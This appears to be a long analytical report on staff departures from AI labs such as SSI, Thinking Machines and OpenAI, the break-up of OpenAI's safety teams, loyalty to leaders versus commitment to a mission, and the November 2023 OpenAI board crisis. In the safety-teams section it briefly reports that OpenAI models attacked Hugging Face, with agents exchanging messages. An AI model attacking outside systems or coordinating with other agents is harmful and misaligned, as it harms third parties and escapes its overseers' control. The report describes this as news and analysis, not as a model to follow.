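SSI has raised more than $7 billion and is valued at $32 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* puts its headcount at somewhat more than 50, which works out to around $600 million per employee. SSI has no product or revenue to justify that price, so investors are paying for what they expect from Sutskever and a small team around him.

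SSI's first chief executive, Gross, left in mid-2025 for Meta's new Superintelligence Labs, and Sutskever took over. In July 2026 the chip maker Nvidia agreed to a deal with SSI, reportedly worth several billion dollars, that will increase the lab's computing power about tenfold. Gross's departure evidently did little harm to the lab's funding, because its investors were backing Sutskever.

Outsiders cannot see the effect on the research. In August 2026 one of SSI's investors, Gavin Baker, announced that a first model was days away. By the middle of November the lab had released no model, paper or demonstration, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026). Nvidia saw some of the secret work before investing and praised it, but its praise is not fully independent because it also supplies the chips that SSI will use.

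### Thinking Machines Lab

Thinking Machines is the clearest case of a young lab losing people in a group. It raised $2 billion in July 2025 at a $12 billion valuation. A co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, went to Meta that autumn. In one week of January 2026 it lost five more people, four of them to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*. They included two more co-founders, Luke Metz and Barret Zoph (the chief technology officer), and a member of the founding team, Sam Schoenholz. The lab dismissed Zoph on the day OpenAI announced his hiring, and the two companies gave conflicting accounts of why.

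Kahn and Goldman (2026) wrote in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that Metz and Schoenholz were to report to Zoph at OpenAI. That suggests they moved as a unit, following Zoph rather than Murati. But a former OpenAI researcher in touch with the startup's staff told Kahn and Goldman that the exits had "more to do with money than otherwise". Large offers to five people can produce the same pattern as loyalty to one of them. Kahn and Goldman also mentioned scarce computing power and earlier frustration about what the startup was going to sell.

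The same researcher suspected that OpenAI had wanted to damage Murati's fundraising, because investors dislike it when a founding team breaks up. If so, OpenAI had realized that hiring people away could hurt her lab by more than the value of those people. A lab that depends on a few people has to try to keep each of them, while a richer competitor can choose which one to bid for.

Murati made Soumith Chintala the new chief technology officer. He came from Meta and had co-created PyTorch, a widely used software library for building neural networks, according to Outlook Business' *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab Takes Talent Hit*. Six months later the lab released its first model, Inkling, which developers can download and modify. Ghaffary (2026) quoted the company's admission that Inkling "is not the strongest model available today" in *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model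 for broad use*. The lab's revenue comes from Tinker, a tool that customers such as the hedge fund Bridgewater use to adapt existing models.

Investors are still interested in Thinking Machines Lab. Before the January exits, the lab was discussing a valuation of $50 billion. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported that in September it was in talks at $40 billion or more. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) reported that the round might reach $5 billion to $6 billion, with about half from Nvidia. Nikita Statsenko (2026) reported on the Russian business site rb.ru that a third of the team had left by November.

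After Thinking Machines lost a third of its people, investors were still discussing a price more than three times the $12 billion of its 2025 round, though no sale had been completed. Valuations rose across the industry in this period, and Anthropic's went up about eighteenfold between its 2025 share buyback and its stock-market listing. The higher price therefore doesn't show that the people who left were worth little. That depends on what Thinking Machines would be worth if Zoph and the others had stayed, which may well be more than $40 billion.

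### Yann LeCun's departure from Meta

Meta, which hired people away from both of these start-ups, also lost its own chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and founded Meta's research laboratory FAIR in 2013. In November 2025 he announced that he would leave to start a company. He wanted to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves, because he doubted that language models could lead to human-level intelligence. Several former Meta colleagues joined him.

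By then Mark Zuckerberg had put Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data-labelling company Scale AI, in charge of a new AI division. LeCun was not running the language models that Meta depended on, and the company has since released a new family of them, called Muse. His departure therefore probably did little direct harm to Meta's current products. Meta mostly lost a hedge against its own strategy. The loss will matter little if language models keep improving, but if LeCun is right, Meta will have lost the people best placed to help it change course. However, LeCun said Meta would be a partner of his new company.

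### What happened to OpenAI's safety teams

A lab can also depend on particular people to check whether its models are dangerous. If those people leave, customers may notice nothing, and the product may even come out sooner. OpenAI has closed or broken up several teams that did this work, so it is possible to trace where it went.

OpenAI set up the superalignment team in 2023, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team that month. The company said it was integrating the work more deeply into the rest of its research. Leike went to Anthropic to do similar work. John Schulman took over alignment research at OpenAI, then left in August.

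The research therefore continued, partly in other OpenAI teams and partly at a competitor. But the named team ended, and so did the arrangement that let outsiders ask whether it was getting the fifth of computing power it had been promised. The departures may not have caused this. Leike wrote as he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, which suggests that its support inside the company was weakening before it lost its leaders.

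OpenAI's AGI-readiness team advised the company on whether it and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence. Its head, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, saying that he wanted more freedom to publish and that no lab was ready. OpenAI closed the team, moved its economic research to the chief economist and reassigned the remaining staff. The company said it supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry, but this did not explain why the team had to close. The job of telling executives that they are unprepared is harder to move to another department than economic research, because it requires someone with the standing to do it.

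A third group, the mission alignment team, had existed since September 2024 to promote the company's stated mission. OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and had left the company by August.

The most disputed case is Preparedness, the team that assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* noted that this came soon after the company disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI denied the report on 18 August, but the Financial Times has not withdrawn it. An OpenAI spokesperson said that research leaders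 for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

The two sides disagree less than it seems, since both say the work continues with a separate owner for each danger, and they differ over whether that still counts as a team. OpenAI had earlier called the change streamlining. There is a decent argument for it, since a specialist who sits with the engineers may catch a problem that a central office would only report on. But dangers can combine. Each specialist might pass a model that is fairly good at both hacking and improving itself, while someone who saw both results might worry. Jain could be the person who sees both, if she has the time and the authority.

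In early August, after the reorganisation, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking ability had reached what the company called a critical threshold. So some part of the safety process still worked. The company has not said who made the decision, which makes it hard to know whether it came from the new structure or from habits people had kept from the old one.

Preparedness is also evidence against the idea that a safety team collapses when its leader leaves. Its head, Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February, stayed at the company and moved to studying AI that improves itself. Achiam was also still employed when his team closed. In both cases OpenAI reorganised the work and then gave the leader a different role. Only superalignment and AGI readiness closed just after their heads had left, and OpenAI could have appointed successors. Pachocki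 replaced Sutskever as chief scientist, but nobody took over the superalignment team.

Other safety and ethics leaders did leave OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left in July as the company folded safety back into research. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). They were part of a wider turnover. Business Insider had counted twelve executive departures that year by August. With so many departures, an outsider can't easily tell whether these two reflected a judgement about safety or a general clear-out before a stock-market listing.

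### Comparing the losses

These cases don't provide figures comparable to the 8 and the 52 in the worked example, but they can be roughly ranked. The direct loss looks smallest at Meta and OpenAI, which had other people ready to run the main models. It was probably larger at xAI, where Musk had to bring in managers from his other companies and engineers from Cursor. Following loss was largest, relative to the lab's size, at Thinking Machines, though pay may account for much of it. Few people left OpenAI to join Sutskever and Murati compared with the number who stayed, but those who left helped start two labs that investors value at tens of billions of dollars. That sum doesn't measure OpenAI's loss, because most of it is money that investors would never have taken from OpenAI.

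In every case the person with the most influence over the lab stayed. Musk still runs xAI, Altman still runs OpenAI and Murati still runs Thinking Machines. Gross was SSI's chief executive when he left, but its investors were backing Sutskever. The departures are therefore evidence about how much labs depend on the people just below the top. They don't show what would happen if a dominant leader left, which accounts for most of the danger in the worked example.

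They also can't show whether departures caused a lab's problems or resulted from them. Before most of xAI's founders left, its AI companions had failed to attract enough use, regulators were pursuing it over sexualised images that Grok had made, and its coding tools were behind. A founder who saw these problems had good reason to leave, and the lab might have needed rebuilding even if all eleven had stayed.

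Growth, by contrast, can hide the loss of a team. OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year by August 2026, but that figure doesn't show whether anyone had taken over the superalignment team's work. The Hugging Face attack is ambiguous evidence of such a loss. People at OpenAI had noticed the agents exchanging messages by May, when Preparedness was still intact, so breaking up that team cannot have caused the failure. The earlier closures might have contributed, or the old teams might have missed it too. To find out whether a safety function had survived its leader's departure, an overseer would have to compare its work before and after, starting with how long testers get with each model and how often they manage to delay one.

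## How loyalty to a leader differs from commitment to a mission

When two researchers left Thinking Machines Lab with Barret Zoph, outsiders could not tell whether they were following him or taking a better offer. The motives of people who stay are just as hard to judge, because devotion to the chief executive or to the lab's purpose could lead an engineer to work late for years.

*Leader loyalty* is a disposition to support a particular leader even when doing so harms the organisation's mission. *Mission commitment* is a disposition to support the organisation's stated purpose even when doing so means opposing its leader. The difference lies in what someone would do if the leader and the mission conflicted, so it can go unnoticed for years if no such conflict arises.

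Staff face a *divergence case* when serving the leader and serving the mission require different acts. Suppose a lab has promised to finish a set of safety tests before it releases any model. A rival is about to launch, and the chief executive asks a tester to sign off with a third of the tests undone. She would have to refuse him to serve the mission. On most other days, she serves both by testing carefully.

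### Why ordinary behaviour reveals so little

Suppose an observer thinks the tester is equally likely to be loyal to the leader or committed to the mission, and then watches her work carefully for five years. If both kinds of tester nearly always work carefully, the observer has learned nothing about which kind she is, and watching for another twenty years would not help.

Suppose a chief executive asks a tester to sign off before all the tests are done, and an observer thinks she is equally likely to be loyal to the leader or committed to the mission. Suppose also that 80% of leader-loyal testers would sign, along with 20% of mission-committed testers, who might honestly think the missing tests are trivial. If she signs, the observer should raise the probability that she is leader-loyal from 50% to 80%.

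Other pressures, such as money, can make a signature weaker evidence of loyalty to the leader. If refusing would cost her $4 million in shares, perhaps 95% of leader-loyal testers and 85% of mission-committed ones would sign. Her signature would then raise the observer's estimate that she is loyal to the leader only from 50% to about 53%. A refusal would be more informative, raising the estimate that she is committed to the mission from 50% to 75%.

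Loyalty to a leader and commitment to a mission both come in degrees, and one person can have both. A tester might accept one less week of testing for a leader she admires but refuse to falsify a result for him. Asking how much damage to the mission she would accept for his sake is therefore more useful than asking whether she is loyal.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's missions are so broad that people can disagree about whether following a leader conflicts with them. Such conflicts are much easier to recognise when a lab has made a specific promise, such as to finish a list of tests before release.

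### What workplace surveys measure

Psychologists mostly study these attachments under the name of commitment. *A Review and Reconceptualization of Organizational Commitment* (Reichers, 1985) argued that employees have several commitments, to the goals and values of different groups, and that treating commitment to an employer as a single thing was therefore too crude. *Foci and Bases of Commitment* (Becker, 1992) found that commitment to top management, supervisors and work groups helped to explain whether people intended to quit, even after accounting for their commitment to the organisation.

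John Meyer and Natalie Allen distinguished three kinds of commitment. People may stay because they are emotionally attached, because they would lose too much by leaving, or because they feel they ought to. Each of these can tie someone to a person or to an organisation. An engineer might be fond of her chief executive, feel indebted to the lab for sponsoring her visa, and hold shares she would forfeit by leaving.

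Meyer, Morin and Vandenberghe (2015), in *Dual Commitment to Organization and Supervisor*, measured all three bases of commitment in two samples of Belgian graduates, of 481 and 264 people, and checked a year later who had quit. They sorted people into five groups by their pattern of answers. About four in five belonged to groups whose commitment to the supervisor roughly matched their commitment to the organisation. Felt duty to the organisation was especially hard to separate from felt duty to the supervisor, with a correlation of more than 0.7 between them in both samples. For emotional attachment the correlation was around 0.4.

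In one small group, 3% of the first sample and 13% of the second, the two commitments did not match. These people were strongly committed to their supervisor but stayed with the organisation largely because they saw nowhere else to go. A supervisor's departure would presumably matter most to them, yet an employer who looked only at who stayed would have had no reason to single them out. None of the roughly 15 in the first sample left within the year, and about 7% of those in the second did, compared with 9% and 8% of people moderately committed to both supervisor and organisation.

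Attachment to an organisation can spread to the people who run it. *Affective Commitment to Organizations and Supervisors and Turnover* reports that, among 317 employees surveyed three times, changes in attachment to the organisation came before changes in attachment to the supervisor. In a second sample, the link was stronger among employees who thought their supervisor shared the organisation's values. A leader who seems to embody a mission may therefore gain the loyalty of people who joined for the mission.

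These surveys are seriously limited for studying AI labs because they measure attachment to the organisation and not to its purpose. Someone who agrees with the item "I feel like part of the family at my organization" may care little what the organisation is for. At OpenAI, the two attachments could conflict sharply over the Charter's promise to assist a safety-conscious rival that is closer to artificial general intelligence. Employees committed to the mission might insist on keeping that promise, but doing so could ruin the company, which would give employees attached to the company reason to resist.

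### Who leaves when a manager leaves

A manager's departure separates attachment to the manager from attachment to the employer, because staff can no longer stay with both. Ballinger, Lehman and Schoorman (2010), in *Leader-member exchange and turnover before and after succession events*, studied 330 employees of 45 veterinary hospitals and measured the quality of each employee's working relationship with the leader. Before any change of leader, employees with good relationships were less likely to leave than those with poor ones. In the nine hospitals where the leader changed, they became more likely to leave.

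Attachment to the person would explain that reversal. But nine hospitals is a small sample, and a good relationship with a boss also brings practical advantages that a successor might not continue.

A much larger study, *Initial and Longer-Term Change in Unit-Level Turnover Following Leader Succession* (Li, Hausknecht and Dragoni, 2020), followed 287 sites of an American hospitality company, where about 2.6% of core staff quit in an average month. On average, a general manager's departure had no detectable effect on quitting, but there was a modest effect that depended on how good the manager had been. The estimates imply that quitting rose by about 0.4 percentage points in the month after a manager with the top performance rating of 5 left, and fell by about as much after one rated 2 left.

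The best managers' sites had lower quitting rates to begin with, and the rise after those managers left brought the rates close to normal. They then rose slowly over the following months. If lab researchers behaved like this, *p* (the chance in the earlier worked example that most of them follow a departing leader) would be small. However, a hotel manager who leaves rarely starts a rival company with billions of dollars to spend on hiring.

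Some of the extra quitting after a manager leaves is probably due to disruption rather than loyalty. Laudio, which sells management software to hospitals, found that the annual retention of nurses was two to four percentage points lower after their manager moved, whether the manager had left the organisation or been promoted. A nurse is unlikely to resign in order to follow a manager who was promoted. Stehlík (2025), in *Unexpected protective effect of having a good manager?*, had expected staff to be more likely to leave after a good manager resigned, but a real workplace dataset hinted at the opposite. A good manager might leave behind a team that works well without her. A blog post about one dataset is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that the best-liked leaders always take people with them.

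Some staff follow a manager to a new employer. Chen, Dal-Ri and colleagues (2025), in *Poaching, Raids, and Managerial Compensation*, traced 5,722 cases in which a Brazilian firm hired a manager directly from another. On average, about two workers came with each manager, and at least one more came within a few months. These workers tended to be more able than other new hires in comparable jobs. Chen and colleagues concluded that the managers knew whom to recruit, and that favouritism did not explain the pattern. If so, many of the followers may have moved because someone who knew their work offered them a better job. Losing two or three people is far from a mass exit, though it could badly hurt a lab of fifty if they were key staff.

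### Weber on charisma and rules

The German sociologist Max Weber's concept of charismatic authority fits some founders. Under charismatic authority, people obey a particular person because they believe he has extraordinary gifts. In *Economy and Society*, published in 1922 after his death, Weber distinguished this from two other reasons why people accept someone's right to command. Under legal authority, they obey rules and whoever holds office under those rules. Under traditional authority, they follow long-standing custom.

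Charisma in Weber's sense depends on followers' belief, so leaders have to keep proving themselves. A prophet needs miracles, a warlord needs victories, and the founder of a lab might need better models and successful funding rounds. If leaders fail for long enough, their followers are likely to stop believing in them.

Charismatic authority also has a succession problem. The leader will eventually die or leave, but his followers want the enterprise to continue, partly because their incomes and positions depend on it. They therefore convert his authority into a more regular form, a process Weber called the routinisation of charisma. They may search for someone with similar gifts, or the leader may name a successor. They may also come to believe that the special quality belongs to an office. A Catholic, for example, can accept a sacrament from a priest she dislikes because she thinks his authority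 comes from ordination.

An AI lab's charter or safety committee can be an attempt to turn loyalty to the founder into commitment to the mission while the founder is still there. It has succeeded if staff follow the rules even when someone they don't admire enforces them. This is hard to judge while the founder supports the rules, because staff may be obeying them only for his sake. If he drops a rule and nobody objects, staff were probably following it out of loyalty to him.

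### Loyalty to persons and loyalty to causes

In Weber's account, followers of a charismatic leader are loyal to a person, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can be loyal to anything more abstract than people and their groups. The American philosopher Josiah Royce disagreed, defining loyalty in 1908 as the "willing and practical and thoroughgoing devotion of a person to a cause". In *Loyalty*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Kleinig writes that Royce's critics consider "commitment" and "integrity" better words for devotion to a principle. Kleinig leans towards the critics and notes that even Royce ended up describing devotion to a cause as devotion to a community.

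Loyalty to a leader differs from commitment to a mission because a leader can make requests and change them, whereas a written mission has to be interpreted before anyone can act on it. Leaders are usually best placed to interpret the mission, which gives them an opportunity to turn commitment to it into support for themselves.

Kleinig describes how subjects distressed by a corrupt king learned to distinguish loyalty to the institution of kingship from loyalty to the king himself, partly to avoid charges of treason. An employee who opposes a chief executive in the name of the lab's mission makes a similar distinction.

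Philosophers also disagree about whether loyalty is compatible with good judgement. R. E. Ewin argued that loyalty requires people to set good judgement aside, and so cannot be a virtue. Ashley Purdy (2025) holds that a loyal person typically acts as soon as she sees that an act would help the person she is loyal to, and resists reconsidering. Simon Keller, writing mainly about patriotism, argued that people tend to explain away evidence against loyalties they did not choose, which he calls bad faith. Employees choose where they work, so Keller's argument applies to them less directly. But someone who joined a lab at 22, and whose friends, savings and reputation are now tied to it, may be just as unwilling to look closely at it.

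Kleinig replies that loyal people normally trust someone because they judge that person to be trustworthy, and evidence can overturn that judgement. He also points to the loyal opposition, whose members criticise an institution because they want it to do well. Both sides seem right about some people. A board's practical problem is to find out whether evidence can still change its own staff's loyalty.

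### Motives that resemble leader loyalty

Suppose an engineer says she will resign unless the board reinstates the chief executive it has just dismissed. Loyalty to him would explain this, but so would several other motives. An observer can tell these motives apart by finding out what would make her withdraw the threat.

An engineer who wants a departed leader back may simply believe that he serves the mission best. If so, she should change her mind if she becomes convinced that his successor would serve it better. An engineer loyal to the leader himself could accept the same evidence and still want him back.

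An employee may care most about her colleagues. If her team decided to stay under a new leader, she would stay too, however much she liked the old one. Close ties across an organisation can therefore reduce its dependence on one person. Maryland Smith's *Guarding Against Turnover Contagion* (2017) describes research by Debra Shapiro and colleagues, who recommend that companies give staff mentors and supporters at every level so that nobody relies too much on a single boss.

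Money is harder to separate from loyalty, because the people closest to a leader often have the most to lose. Baek, Bidwell and Keller (2016), in *My Manager Moved! Manager Mobility and Subordinates’ Career Outcomes*, used eight years of personnel records from a large American healthcare company. Employees' financial rewards fell after their manager moved to another job, more because the new manager was less inclined to favour them than because their work got worse. The effect was stronger for people who had worked with the old manager for longer. A long relationship with a leader can therefore be evidence of financial interest as well as loyalty. If the engineer dropped her threat after the board guaranteed her pay and the value of her shares, money was probably her reason for making it.

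An engineer may sign a letter supporting her chief executive because she fears he will return and remember who didn't, or just because everyone around her is signing. Both motives depend on who can see her choice. A secret ballot would remove most of the fear and some of the conformity, so the signed letter that OpenAI's staff sent in November 2023 is harder to interpret than a secret vote would have been.

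Most people will have more than one of these motives. An engineer might be fond of the chief executive, for example, but still drop her threat to resign if the board protected her shares.

### Three examples

An engineer has spent six years at a rocket company whose mission is to make space travel cheap. The board fires the founder, whom she greatly admires, and he starts a rival firm with the same mission. She resigns and joins him.

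An employee who leaves a rocket company to follow its founder to his new firm looks loyal to him, but her choice may not conflict with the mission of making space travel cheap. If the new firm is as likely to achieve that, her departure hurts her old employer but not the mission. She might even have good reason to think that the new firm is now the one pursuing it. Her choice would conflict with the mission if the old company were a year from flying a cheap rocket and her departure would delay it by five years, or if the new firm planned to sell luxury trips to a few billionaires. If she knew this and still went with him, she would be loyal to him at the mission's expense.

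In another case, the founder of an AI lab announces that he is changing its mission from developing AI safely for everyone's benefit to beating foreign competitors. Nearly all the staff stay.

A test of whether staff are committed to the mission or loyal to the leader has to use the mission as it stood before the leader changed it. If "the mission" means whatever the latest document says, a leader who can edit the document can never depart from it, and employees who accept the edits are always serving it. A mission can still change for good reasons, as when a charity set up to fight polio turns to another disease once a vaccine has worked. So it matters whether the reasons for the new mission persuaded staff, and whether they would have accepted the same reasons from someone else. If they would have revolted had a newly hired chief executive proposed the change, they accepted it mostly out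 of loyalty to the founder.

Staff who stayed after a leader rewrote the mission might have accepted the change from anyone. They may have stayed for the salary and never cared much about either mission. Staying is some evidence of weak commitment to the old mission, but it is not enough to establish strong loyalty to the leader.

An employee who cares about the mission and trusts the leader to know what it requires is the hardest to classify. Suppose a chief executive decides to release a model that a safety researcher would have held back. She concludes that she must have missed something, because he has more information than she does and has often been right when they disagreed.

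An employee may at first defer to a leader for the sake of the mission, much as a patient follows a doctor's advice for the sake of her health. This deference is a form of mission commitment. But if she treats each of his decisions as proof of what the mission requires, none of them can count against him, and she will no longer recognise when his decisions diverge from the mission. From then on she acts as an employee loyal to the leader would, though she would sincerely deny it and may never have chosen to change.

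A rough calculation shows how much a staff member can miss by explaining away a leader's apparent mistakes. Suppose she starts out 90% confident that he has good judgement. Suppose also that one in ten decisions by a leader with good judgement would look wrong to her, because he knows things she doesn't, compared with four in ten by a leader with poor judgement. If the decisions are independent evidence, her confidence should fall to about 69% after one that looks wrong, 36% after two and about 12% after three. If she instead explains each one away, she will still be 90% confident after the tenth.

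Results could change an employee's mind if she can check them without relying on the leader's account. If he said customers would not be able to misuse the model, she can look at what they did with it. She can ask people who had the same information but whose careers do not depend on him. She can also notice whether he keeps promises that have become hard to keep, and whether he tells the board the same things he tells her.

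An employee's trust in a leader is safer if she decides in advance what would count against him. Before the next release, she might write down that she expects him to delay if the model fails a particular test. If he releases it anyway, he may still have a good explanation, but she cannot pretend she expected the release. Her trust no longer rests on evidence if she cannot think of anything he could do to lose it.

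### The case for leader loyalty

A lab should want some loyalty to its leaders. If staff demanded proof before acting on any instruction, the lab would decide very little. People who trust each other can act on many instructions without arguing over them first. Baek and colleagues cite earlier research in which low trust made coordination harder and project teams did worse when they had less experience working with their manager.

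*Foci And Bases Of Employee Commitment*, by Becker, Billings and colleagues, found that job performance was more strongly associated with commitment to supervisors than with commitment to organisations. This gives only limited support to the case for personal devotion, because performance was higher among people who had adopted the supervisor's or the organisation's values as their own, but was not associated with identification with either. A lab might therefore get much of the benefit from staff who share the leader's values and would notice if he abandoned them.

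Loyalty is probably most valuable when a lab is under attack, such as when a competitor offers its researchers large sums or a hostile government threatens its contracts. As in the earlier worked example, each person's decision to stay depends on how many others they expect to stay. A core of people who will stay for the leader's sake can reassure the rest and stop a few resignations from becoming a mass departure. Loyalty can also give the lab time to fix its problems, which is why the economist Albert Hirschman valued it in declining organisations.

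Loyalty to a leader may also rest on better evidence than commitment to a mission does. Someone who has worked with a leader for ten years may have seen him turn down a profitable deal on principle, or admit an expensive mistake to the board. That tells her more about how the lab will behave than a mission statement about benefiting humanity. Commitment to a mission can also lead an employee to do harm. If she is certain that she alone understands the mission, she might leak a dangerous technical secret or deceive her colleagues in its name, and trust in a decent leader could stop her.

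Such evidence has limits, because a leader who behaved well when the company was small may face much stronger temptations once it is worth a trillion dollars. Staff loyalty also needs to withstand rumours, or a rival could break up the lab by spreading them. Loyalty that ends only on serious and specific grounds can meet both concerns. A researcher could reasonably support her chief executive through a year of bad press and poor results, but turn against him if she learned that he had hidden a failed safety test from the board.

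## What the OpenAI staff letter of November 2023 shows

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it. By Monday night, almost every employee had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board brought him back. Staff had several reasons to sign other than loyalty to him, and two of the most prominent signers had helped build the case against him.

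### From the dismissal to Altman's return

The board had six members, including Altman and its chair, Greg Brockman, who was also the company's president. The other four dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They were Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University centre on security and technology.

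Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year. He testified in October 2025 that he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). His chance came after three directors left during 2023. He had also discussed the removal with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, "for a long time", according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

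Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman resigned within hours, and so did three senior researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, who is now chief scientist.

Over the weekend, OpenAI's executives pressed the directors to take Altman back. The directors also discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever recalled a call about it with Dario and Daniela Amodei but did not know which company had approached the other. He was very unhappy with the idea and remembered Toner as the director who liked it most. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

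On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, then hired Altman and Brockman. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that they would lead a new research team "together with colleagues". Fortune (2023) reported that both men were still willing to return to OpenAI if the directors responsible resigned.

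In the letter, released on Monday, the signers wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft, which had assured them there were jobs for everyone. They said they would do so "imminently" unless all the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Nearly 500 people had signed when Neowin published *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, which includes the full text. Vance, Ludlow and Savov put the number at about 600 in *OpenAI staff threaten to quit in favor of Microsoft*. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

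InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reported that Murati and Sutskever were both among the first 500 or so people to sign. Sutskever wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner held out on Monday and were prepared to test whether staff would really quit. Investors were exploring legal action to force them to back down. Rivals were trying to recruit OpenAI's researchers, and Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, offered to match their salaries.

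The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday, and Altman was chief executive again on Wednesday. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, joined as chair, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined as a director. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at that point, and Altman agreed to an outside investigation.

The signers had demanded that every director resign, but they went back to work under a board that still included one of the four who had dismissed Altman. So at least some of what they wrote was a bargaining position. The threat to leave may have been one too, and since the board reinstated Altman, nobody knows how many would have gone to Microsoft.

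### What the staff wrote about the mission

In the letter, staff accused the directors of having "undermined our mission and company" by the way they dismissed Altman, and of lacking "care for our mission and employees". They did not praise Altman, and the letter uses the word "mission" four times and his name three times.

The letter's appeal to OpenAI's mission is only weak evidence that the signers were committed to it. Everyone at OpenAI accepted the mission as a basis for argument, so an employee who cared only about Altman, or only about her shares, would also have had good reason to appeal to it.

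The signers also complained that the board had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever said in his deposition that the executives had told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He said Toner replied, in effect, that it would be consistent.

OpenAI's Charter supports Toner's general point, because it describes a situation in which the company should stop competing and help a rival. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying the company would serve the mission, but that November 2023 was definitely not such a case. He and Toner therefore disagreed more about the facts of that week than about the principle, and someone committed to the mission could have taken either side.

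The threat to join Microsoft is harder to reconcile with the mission. If most of the staff had left, they would have built much the same models under the same leader, but without a nonprofit board above them. An employee who cared mainly about the mission could still reasonably have signed if she expected the board to give in, but she would have had less reason to carry out the threat.

### The trial and its witnesses

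Most of the sworn evidence about the dismissal comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman's side portrayed Musk as determined to control the company. Several witnesses also had to explain why the board had dismissed Altman and why they had wanted him back.

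The nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had filed his suit too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers then dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict therefore did not settle whether Altman had been honest with the board or whether the board had been right to fire him.

The witnesses were describing events more than two years old, and they had their own interests. Toner and McCauley were defending their decision. Murati and Sutskever now run labs that compete with OpenAI, although Sutskever also said his OpenAI holdings were worth around $7 billion, according to Calcalist. Both former executives testified that they had distrusted Altman but had still wanted him to lead the company. That account was awkward for both sides in the case, which makes it somewhat more believable.

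### Loyalty to Altman

If people signed the letter mainly out of loyalty to Altman, we would expect those who distrusted him to have refused. We would also expect the loyal signers to have wanted him back even if the board had shown them good evidence of his dishonesty.

The best evidence of loyalty is the resignations on the Friday, before there was a letter. Pachocki and two other researchers resigned when they could not have known that hundreds of colleagues would support them or that Microsoft would offer everyone a job. Brockman resigned too, but he had a grievance of his own because he had just lost his seat on the board. The researchers may have been as loyal to Brockman as to Altman, or just angry about how the board had treated both men.

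Murati is the clearest counterexample. She testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and that he had undermined her in her job. But she had wanted him to stay as chief executive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Mint reported that she described her criticisms as mostly "management related", and an employee can think a chief executive manages badly but still consider him the best person available. (The two reports disagree about whether she accused Altman or Musk of "creating chaos".)

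Sutskever's case against Altman was more serious. His memo to the directors accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and he testified that he had thought dismissal was appropriate. He voted to dismiss Altman, then signed the staff letter three days later. Nothing in his testimony suggests that his opinion of Altman had improved by then.

The staff's reaction also surprised Sutskever. He denied under oath a Wall Street Journal report that he had expected employees to cheer, but said he had not expected them to feel strongly either way. He had worked with them since the company began. Either he had badly misread them, or much of the strong feeling arose over the weekend, when staff began to fear for the company. If much of it arose then, the letter is a poor guide to how loyal they were before Altman was fired.

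### Keeping the company intact

Some people may have signed because they thought the company would otherwise collapse. If so, they should have been willing to accept a different leader who could hold it together, and more people should have signed as collapse looked more likely.

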